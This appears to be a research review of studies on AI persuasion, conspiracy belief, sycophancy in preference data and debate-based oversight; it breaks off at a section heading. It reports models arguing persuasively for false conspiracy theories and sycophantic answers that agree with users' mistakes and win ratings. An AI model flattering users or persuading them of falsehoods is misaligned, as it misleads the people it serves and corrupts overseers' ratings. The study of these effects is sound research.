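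A third experiment varied how technical the arguments were. People who received arguments in beginners' language that was too basic for their stated knowledge of investing changed their minds 29 points less than people whose arguments matched their knowledge. Graduate-level jargon did not work clearly better or worse than matched language. Ross and colleagues think that simple language made the model seem less competent, and participants did rate it lower. But the groups also differed in knowledge. A mismatch had to span at least three of seven knowledge levels, so nobody with below-average knowledge could be in the group whose arguments were too basic. In the first experiment, people with above-average knowledge had changed their minds 23 points less than those below average, so this difference between the groups could account for much of the 29-point gap.

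The jargon is harder to dismiss as a reason people changed their minds. The people who received it rated themselves as average investors at best, and they are unlikely to have fully followed arguments about factor models and options pricing. They still changed their minds and found the model convincing. Some people may therefore accept an explanation because it sounds expert.

### Correct answers without better judgement

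In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation can teach people to recognise the next falsehood for themselves. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

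Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points during the discussions. People who had first answered wrongly changed their answer in 81% of conversations. The researchers had removed the items that the model got wrong, so participants could improve just by accepting what it told them.

People did not get better at judging items on their own. Their accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain, so any improvement was probably small. At the end of the last session, accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower than at the end of the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

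Rani and colleagues interpret this second decline as a possible sign of dependence on the AI. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence against learning, because the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and participants may have grown tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session. Some of them still felt that they were learning. Over the month, 27% went from doubting the AI's help to expressing more confidence in it, so people's own reports are a poor measure of what an explanation has taught them.

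### Volunteers and self-reported beliefs

Most of these participants came from online panels and had agreed to take part in research. The results leave out people who refuse to discuss a belief, and outside a study a user can close the window after the first sentence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand partly addressed this by repeating their trial on a panel known for inattentive respondents. Belief fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group, which was less than in either main experiment but still clearly above zero. However, the results still included only respondents who finished the conversation.

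Participants reported their beliefs minutes after a model had argued with them, and some may have lowered their ratings to be agreeable. Comparing them with a control group can't remove this problem, because people who talked about pets or firefighters felt no such pressure. The follow-ups are more convincing because people answered them weeks later, without the model in front of them. Ross and colleagues did not observe what people did with their money, and people who give a financial misconception a lower rating may not invest any differently.

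### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims in the 2024 trial as true and 0.8% as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The trial could therefore show that true explanations persuade people, but not whether they persuade because they are true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversations with AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, and then talked to a model that argued for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6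 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

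The standard version of GPT-4o gave almost the same results, so its ordinary safeguards made little difference. The last three models come from the fourth experiment, which also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When instructed to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions.

These results mean that a reader's conviction is weak evidence that an explanation is true. A person who learns a dozen supposed facts in five minutes can't check them during the conversation, and invented facts can seem just as relevant as real ones. Large changes in belief were more common, however, when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

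The truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points with any model that argued for it. People may be more careful about claims that could embarrass them, although nobody had to publish their post.

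The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have misled them, then talked to another model that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Some of the drop may be compliance, as with the stronger debrief that Clayton and colleagues tested, because the notice left little doubt about what the researchers considered true. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone had repeated the theory to friends or built on it, and nobody measured belief again.

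### Requiring accuracy

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in a theory now rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for it, but still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against it. The researchers call these results exploratory because they did not register the experiment separately in advance.

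The instruction weakened the case for the theories in two ways. In 15% of the conversations where the model should have argued for a theory, it failed to, often because it began to list facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model's arguments had 64% of their former effect. By rough arithmetic, each change accounts for about half of the overall reduction.

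Accuracy did not remove the effect altogether, because a model can mislead people with true statements. For instance, a model could argue that the sun looks yellow from space by saying that astronomers call it a yellow dwarf and that space agencies publish yellow pictures of it. Both statements are true, but the name refers to a class of stars and the pictures often use artificial colour. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by 5 to 12 points. Fact-checking explanations sentence by sentence will therefore miss some misleading ones.

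### How participants rated the AI

After the conversations, participants also rated the AI. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They found it more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. The standard version of GPT-4o received similar ratings, but the difference in trust was no longer clear.

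The difference in argument ratings is d = 0.33. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random person who heard the case for a theory would rate the arguments higher than one who heard the case against it. Each participant heard only one side, so these ratings don't show which answer someone would choose after hearing both.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people learned more surprising things from the case for a theory than from the case against it. Participants had also chosen theories that they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgement. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, participants rated the AI higher when it argued against the theories, which is hard to reconcile with the first two experiments and with the paper's own discussion.

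Participants were no better at noticing bias. In the first experiment, they rated the AI as about equally biased whichever side it argued, even though 26.5% of its supporting claims were false when it argued for the theories and 11.8% were false when it argued against them.

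## Preference data and rater experiments: when a correction beats agreement

Each participant in those conversations heard only one side, but a rater chooses between competing answers. Sharma and colleagues were the first to test directly which answer raters choose when one corrects a misconception and the other defends it. People usually chose the correction when it came with an explanation, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. In records of ordinary rating work, raters modestly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right.

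### Explained corrections against persuasive agreement

Sharma and colleagues took about 75 of their 266 misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that many people answer wrongly, and about 50 from a podcast about diet and health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches. For each one, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the misconception.

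The researchers gave the agreeing answers a large advantage. For each misconception, a model instructed to deceive people subtly wrote 4,096 answers, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The same model wrote the explained corrections, each a paragraph refuting the misconception, but the paper doesn't describe a similar selection among them. The bare corrections were short sentences such as "That seems wrong to me."

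The researchers scored all three kinds of answer with the reward model for Claude 2, but showed human raters only the explained corrections and the agreeing answers.

| Comparison | Claude 2's reward model | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correction or agreement | Agreement scored higher for 95% of misconceptions | Not tested |
| Explained correction or agreement, all misconceptions | Correction usually scored higher | Usually chose the correction |
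| Explained correction or agreement, hardest group | Agreement scored higher for 45% of misconceptions | Chose the correction less reliably |

The hardest group contains 33 misconceptions, so 45% is about 15 of them. With so few, the figure for similar misconceptions in general could plausibly be from about 30% to 60%.

Corrections competed far better with agreeing answers when they included an explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that the reasons were convincing. The bare corrections were much shorter than the agreeing answers and gave the user almost no information, and a reward model could score them lower for that alone. A short correction that firmly stated the truth might have scored better.

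The five judgments of each pair gave 1,330 choices. Sharma and colleagues graph the human results but don't give percentages for them in the text. Nobody asked these raters, who were not the users in the conversations, what they believed beforehand, so a rater who chose the correction may have changed their mind or may have known the truth all along.

Many raters probably knew the truth, because most of the misconceptions were easy to recognise as false, at least for a language model. Claude 2 gave 76% of them less than a 1% chance of being true. The hardest group includes some claims on which the evidence is less clear than it is for the colour of the sun, such as the claim that learning music helps people think. Sharma and colleagues warn that some statements on their list may be true, so choosing the agreeing answer may sometimes be a smaller mistake than it seems.

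The agreeing answers in most real comparisons would be less persuasive than the ones in this experiment, so explained corrections would probably do better there. The experiment is closer to a situation where training has already made an assistant good at defending whatever the user believes.

### What 15,000 ordinary choices reward

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of sycophancy in preference data that developers had already collected. They took 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own views. To estimate how much each feature affected people's choices, the researchers used the formula that links a reward model's scores to choices, but replaced the score gap with a weighted sum of the features:

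$$s(A) - s(B) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{23} x_{23}$$

Here x is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and w is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had set aside. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points (from 50% to 56%). Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement.

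The weights add up, so raters can prefer a correction overall even if it scores lower on agreement. With invented weights of 0.24 for agreement and 0.20 for truthfulness, they would choose a falsehood that agrees with the user over an otherwise equal correction 51% of the time. If the correction were also more informative, with a weight of 0.10 for informativeness, they would choose the correction 51% of the time.

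The measure of agreement is very broad, because GPT-4 judged which answer better fitted the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A recipe without meat fits a vegetarian's preferences, but giving them one isn't sycophantic. The analysis also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show whether people reward agreement with false claims in particular.

### Separating true claims from false ones

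*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction. The Meta researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and used an AI model to grade the 41,783 in which the user had made at least one claim. The model judged whether each claim was valid and rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit agreement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

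| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Without the ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. The size of the gap depended on what the user had claimed:

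| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People are right to prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. Sharma and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, so some of the preference for agreement they found there probably came from users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, in all three datasets, chosen answers were less likely than rejected ones to challenge a user inappropriately. Raters who dislike inappropriate challenges will seem to like agreement.

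The new analysis therefore narrows the earlier conclusion. Matching a user's views helps an answer win, but that doesn't mean people generally reward flattery or prefer to hear that they are right when they are wrong. For invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement. If users are usually right, a reward model trained on good choices may still learn to score agreement highly in general, including when a user is wrong.

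Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured inappropriate agreement directly, by counting answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The answers people chose had this fault only slightly more often than the ones they rejected, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because both answers or neither had the fault in at least 80% of comparisons. When only one answer had it, people chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, this preference is not much weaker than the preference for agreement in general.

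A false factual claim is the closest match to a misconception. Among American raters in Community Alignment, the gap was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and 3.4 points for valid ones, the opposite of what the overall pattern suggests. But the 10.1 comes from 375 comparisons, which represent only about 125 choices because each choice among four answers produced three comparisons. The standard error is between 4 and 6 points, so the difference between valid and invalid claims could be due to chance.

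The grader's errors add further uncertainty. In a test on 299 answers, it matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time, and all 24 of its errors were false alarms. It was less dependable on the real preference data, where it found inappropriate agreement in 42% of answers, while two other AI graders found it in 31% and 32% of the same answers. All three graders found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the result is fairly certain. If many of the errors were random, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

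Neither analysis of preference data shows how much an explanation helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale measures how strongly an answer challenges the user, so a firm challenge without reasons can score the same as one with good reasons.

### Why a rater might reward a false answer

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives two reasons why raters might choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. The answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may hold the same misconception. An explanation is more likely to help in the second case, because in the first the rater already knows the user is wrong.

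If raters mostly reward their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. The paper conjectures that such ratings produce more sycophantic models. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, because users there vote on answers to their own messages. But the Chatbot Arena data also include more users who resist correction. When users there made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. A user's attitude may therefore matter as much as whether they wrote the question.

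*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agreeable tone by itself attracts raters. The study used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, a language model wrote two versions of an answer, meant to differ only in how much agreement and praise they contained. Three people judged each pair, and they preferred the more sycophantic version about half the time, so they showed no overall preference for it. Language models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge could therefore introduce a preference for agreement that the raters did not have.

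Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar difference for vague answers, which make many broad statements and few specific ones. Reward models favoured these answers, and their rankings differed from the majority choice of human judges on more than half of the pairs. A hedged answer about a misconception may therefore score better with a reward model than with people. However, the vague answers in this test were responses to technical questions, not attempts to avoid telling a user that a claim was false.

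### How many raters an explanation has to convince

How often an explained correction wins depends on how many raters hold the misconception and how many of them the explanation convinces. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any study.

Suppose raters choose between an explained correction and an agreeing answer. A share m of them hold the misconception, and the explanation convinces a share c of these. The rest of the believers, m(1 − c) of all raters, choose the agreeing answer, and everyone else chooses the correction:

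$$P(\text{correction chosen}) = 1 - m(1 - c)$$

The correction wins more than half the time if

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{2m}$$

If 60% of raters hold the misconception, the explanation has to convince more than 17% of them; if 80% hold it, more than 37.5%.

| Raters who hold the misconception | Share of them to convince | Correction wins if c = 0 | If c = 25% | If c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 60% | 70% | 80% |
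| 60% | 17% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

When fewer than half of the raters hold the misconception, the correction wins even if the explanation convinces nobody. That could account for much of the human result in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, since most of the misconceptions in it were easy. Persuasive explanations matter most when a majority of raters hold the misconception.

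In the 2024 conspiracy trial, 27.4% of believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, which is a rough estimate of c. If an explanation convinced the same share of raters who held a misconception, the correction would win 56% of choices when 60% of raters held it, but 42% when 80% did.

Sharma and colleagues suggest improving a reward model by combining the judgments of more people. If raters choose independently, this helps only when each is more likely than not to choose the correction. A majority of five will choose the correction 68% of the time if each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

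The model assumes that raters always choose the answer they believe, but some who know the truth will prefer the kinder answer, and some who still hold the misconception will choose the correction because it is better written. The model also leaves out hedged answers, which could take votes from either side. Raters who choose at random matter less, because they bring the result closer to 50% but don't change which answer wins.

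The agreeing answer may also persuade people who started with the truth, a serious possibility given how well AI models have argued for conspiracy theories. If it wins over a share d of them, the condition becomes

$$c > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - (1 - m)(1 - d)}{m}$$

With m = 60% and d = 25%, the explanation has to convince 33% of the believers instead of 17%. With m = 80% and the same d, it has to convince 44%.

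### Why a rating task may give a different result

The value of c may be lower in a rating task than in a debunking trial. The AI in the conspiracy trial responded to each person's own reasons, while raters read a single general paragraph next to a case for the falsehood. A rater who finds the science unfamiliar may choose the answer that is easier to follow, which will often be the one that agrees with common sense.

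There are also reasons to expect a higher value. The trials recruited people who believed a theory and could explain why, whereas many raters hold a common misconception only because they have never questioned it. Raters also need only a slight preference to choose between two answers, so someone whose belief falls only from 90 to 55 may still be impressed enough by the explanation to choose the answer that contains it.

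Raters may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the task. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm depend on values more than judgments of fact do, but a rater who knows little about why the sun looks yellow may also rely on tone, length or the order of the answers.

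### Belief change and ratings in the same people

To measure c directly, researchers would ask raters what they believe, have them choose between an explained correction and an answer that agrees with them, and then ask about their belief again. No published study appears to have done this for misconceptions. The trials in which AI models argued for and against conspiracy theories recorded beliefs and ratings, but participants did not choose between two answers.

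The closest study is *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 students new to machine learning tried to fix faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions about the task and the other corrected them. The students took quizzes before and after each task. They were less likely to lose their misconceptions when the chatbot agreed with them, and they also did worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

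If this result holds more widely, the threshold model overestimates how reliably people reward a correction that changes their minds. But the agreeing chatbot didn't get better ratings either. A study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and students might have noticed one if they had seen both chatbots' answers to the same question side by side.

People seem to rate an assistant lower for disagreeing about matters of opinion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It didn't change people's opinions more often, but its users were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than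 people who used the model without special instructions.

The two versions that Naveed and Fain made deliberately sycophantic got no better ratings than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users often. Disagreement seems to have lowered approval of the assistant, while extra flattery did not raise it. But these questions have no factual answer, so the assistant could not show people they were wrong, as an explanation about the sun can.

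In two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people similarly rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without changing its effect on them. Ratings can therefore change while a chatbot's influence stays the same, which makes them a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

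People can also respect an argument without trusting its source. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants tended to praise the reasoning of a chatbot that opposed their view, but average trust was 4.56 for that chatbot, 5.17 for one that supported their view, and 5.49 for a balanced one. Balance suits matters of opinion, but if raters also reward a balanced tone when the user is wrong about a fact, they could rate a hedged answer above both agreement and an explained correction.

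## Debate experiments: judges who start with a false belief

A rater comparing a correction with a defence of the misconception is much like the judge of a debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one assigned answer. Two recent studies recorded judges' beliefs before any adviser spoke, so their results show how often judges corrected a false belief after hearing the arguments and how often they abandoned a true one.

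Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Consultancy is closer to how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. A rater comparing two answers can also be in one if both answers take the same side.

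### One adviser, right or wrong

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks. They marked a claim as true or false, questioned GPT-4o over three rounds and then marked it again. The model could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not look up either.

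In the consultancy sessions, the model argued for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy hardly changed over 448 sessions, going from 61.4% to 60.0%, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The falsehood | 90 | 18.9% |
| Right | The truth | 135 | 89.6% |
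| Right | The falsehood | 140 | 49.3% |

A correct consultant persuaded three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong, which is encouraging for corrections that come with an explanation. But an incorrect consultant misled half of those who started out right.

Some judges would have changed their answer anyway. Of those who were wrong at first, 18.9% switched to the truth even though the consultant argued for their original answer. Compared with that group, hearing the case for the truth raised the share of correct answers by 56 points. Among judges who were right at first, hearing the case for the falsehood lowered that share by 40 points. The truth may therefore have had some advantage, but more judges started out right, so more could be misled than corrected. Overall, consultants who argued for the truth raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and those who argued for the falsehood lowered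 it from 61% to 37%. AI models that argued for and against conspiracy theories also had effects of similar size.

### Adding an opponent

In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, and judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Extra time probably doesn't explain the difference, because sessions took about 11 minutes in both set-ups, even though a debate contains more to read.

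The choice of judges might explain why they did better in the debates than in the consultancies. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had practice by then. They might have done better in a second set of consultancies too.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of practice by giving each participant only one session. Its 507 participants, spread over five set-ups, judged claims about little-known science and technology. In one example, people first said whether they thought anyone had developed aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic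 passenger flights, or that it had funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The advisers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 in a consultancy, where a single adviser tried to persuade them, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

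Regression to the mean probably inflated the 16-point gain from debate, since that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points.

The published figures also make it possible to work out who changed their minds. In this table, the debate figures for science and technology come from the three pooled groups:

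| Claims and set-up | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 16% |

In both studies, debate did better than consultancy because fewer people abandoned a correct answer. Debate corrected no more of the people who started out wrong, even though about half of the consultants argued for the falsehood. Consultants who argued for the truth about COVID-19 corrected 75% of the people who started out wrong, compared with 45% in the debates. Presenting the case for a misconception alongside the correction therefore seems to make the correction less effective for people who hold the misconception.

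These shares can also be used in the earlier model of how many raters an explanation has to convince. If raters chose whichever answer they ended up believing, then at the rates from the COVID-19 debates, the correction would win unless more than about 87% of raters started with the misconception. At the rates from the science and technology debates, the limit would be about 69%. Both limits are higher than the one based on the conspiracy trial.

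Combining people's judgments does not reliably correct a misconception they share. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. But in groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the vote after the debate was right only 42% of the time.

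### When a single answer works better

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor stand-in for an assistant that is usually right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore compares debate with a consultancy in which the consultant is never required to defend a false claim. As a rough estimate from the COVID-19 results, a consultant who was right 70% of the time would leave judges as accurate as a debate would, and a more reliable one would leave them more accurate. This assumes that judges would respond to right and wrong consultants as they did in that study.

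An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checked difficult claims based on Wikipedia, with 16 people in each condition. The researchers did not record what people believed beforehand. People who read a single explanation from ChatGPT judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. On the same two sets of claims, people who read explanations for both sides judged 73% and 56% correctly. By these figures, reading a single explanation leads to more correct judgments on average than reading both sides if the single explanation is right more than about 60% of the time.

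In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a model that answered three out of four questions correctly. Their 192 participants, who knew that the model was usually but not always right, answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then talked with the model and answered again. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. The arguments had no clear overall benefit. People who read them were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. Neither group did better than the model alone.

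Opposing arguments therefore protect people from a bad adviser, but they also lead some people to reject good advice. An assistant that gives both sides of a settled question will lead some users to reject the right answer, even though there was little risk of bad advice. A developer who can't tell whether a model's answer is true has more reason to want an opposing argument.

### What the opponent has to add

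Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether debate helps, although in theory it should work for any kind of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the advisers could read. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With AI advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%. The AI consultants misled judges less than the human ones did, at least partly because they were much worse at arguing for wrong answers.

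In later work described by Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that, without such hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate seems to help most when the advisers can supply facts that the judge lacks. For example, an explanation of why the sun looks yellow from the ground gives most people facts they didn't have. But a debater defending the misconception can also supply facts, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell which ones matter.

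More persuasive models could widen the gap between debate and consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debates, judges became more accurate when the advisers were more persuasive. Results from the weak AI consultants of 2023 may therefore understate how much an unopposed model can now mislead people.

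### Sceptics and firmly held beliefs

Debate had a much smaller advantage among the COVID-19 sceptics. They were right 69.0% of the time after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Among judges with mainstream views, the difference was 15.2 points.

The sceptics seem to have been almost as easy to correct as mainstream judges. When they were wrong, a correct consultant persuaded 72% of them, compared with 78% of mainstream judges. Incorrect consultants misled mainstream judges more often. Only 40% of mainstream judges kept a correct first answer, compared with 61% of sceptics, so there were more errors for debate to prevent in the mainstream group. However, a direct test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it is uncertain whether the groups really differ.

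Sceptics were also almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates: they were right 62% of the time, compared with 64%. Many claims concerned details on which few people have a firm opinion, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. Some first answers were probably guesses, which are easier to change than long-held beliefs.

Debates corrected 62% of wrong answers when judges had put their confidence at 40 or below out of 100, but only 33% when they had put it above 70. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people's beliefs would be weak. Among the 45 people in their main debate group who started with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

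### Related claims

If a debate about the flight ban convinces someone that supersonic aircraft exist, they should also do better on other questions about these aircraft, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered one question before the debate and a related one afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the second figure was not clearly better than guessing because its plausible range was 49% to 67%.

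The researchers still suggest that the benefit carries over, because these people scored about as well as those who had answered the same question twice. The groups were too small to support that conclusion, since the difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. A debate may have taught people about supersonic flight in general, or only about the point debated.

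### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had several AI models judge the same debates. Most gained little accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% afterwards.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. The two studies used different models and claims. An instructed belief may also differ from a real one, because a model that keeps it after a debate may only be following instructions.

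Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss each debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such uniform panels, or that the judges held the false beliefs more firmly. In panels that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one, although the difference was clear only in panels of seven. All the judges were AI models, so these results don't show that people find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

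## Training experiments: what models learn when ratings are the reward

Raters' mistakes reach users through training, because a model learns general habits from many individual ratings. Researchers have studied this by comparing models before and after training on ratings or an automatic substitute for them. Models often got better at defending wrong answers when the reward depended only on approval, but they learned to give correct answers that people could follow when it also depended on correctness. Most of these experiments used reading comprehension, code or mathematics, where researchers can check the answers but few raters have a misconception to correct.

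### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

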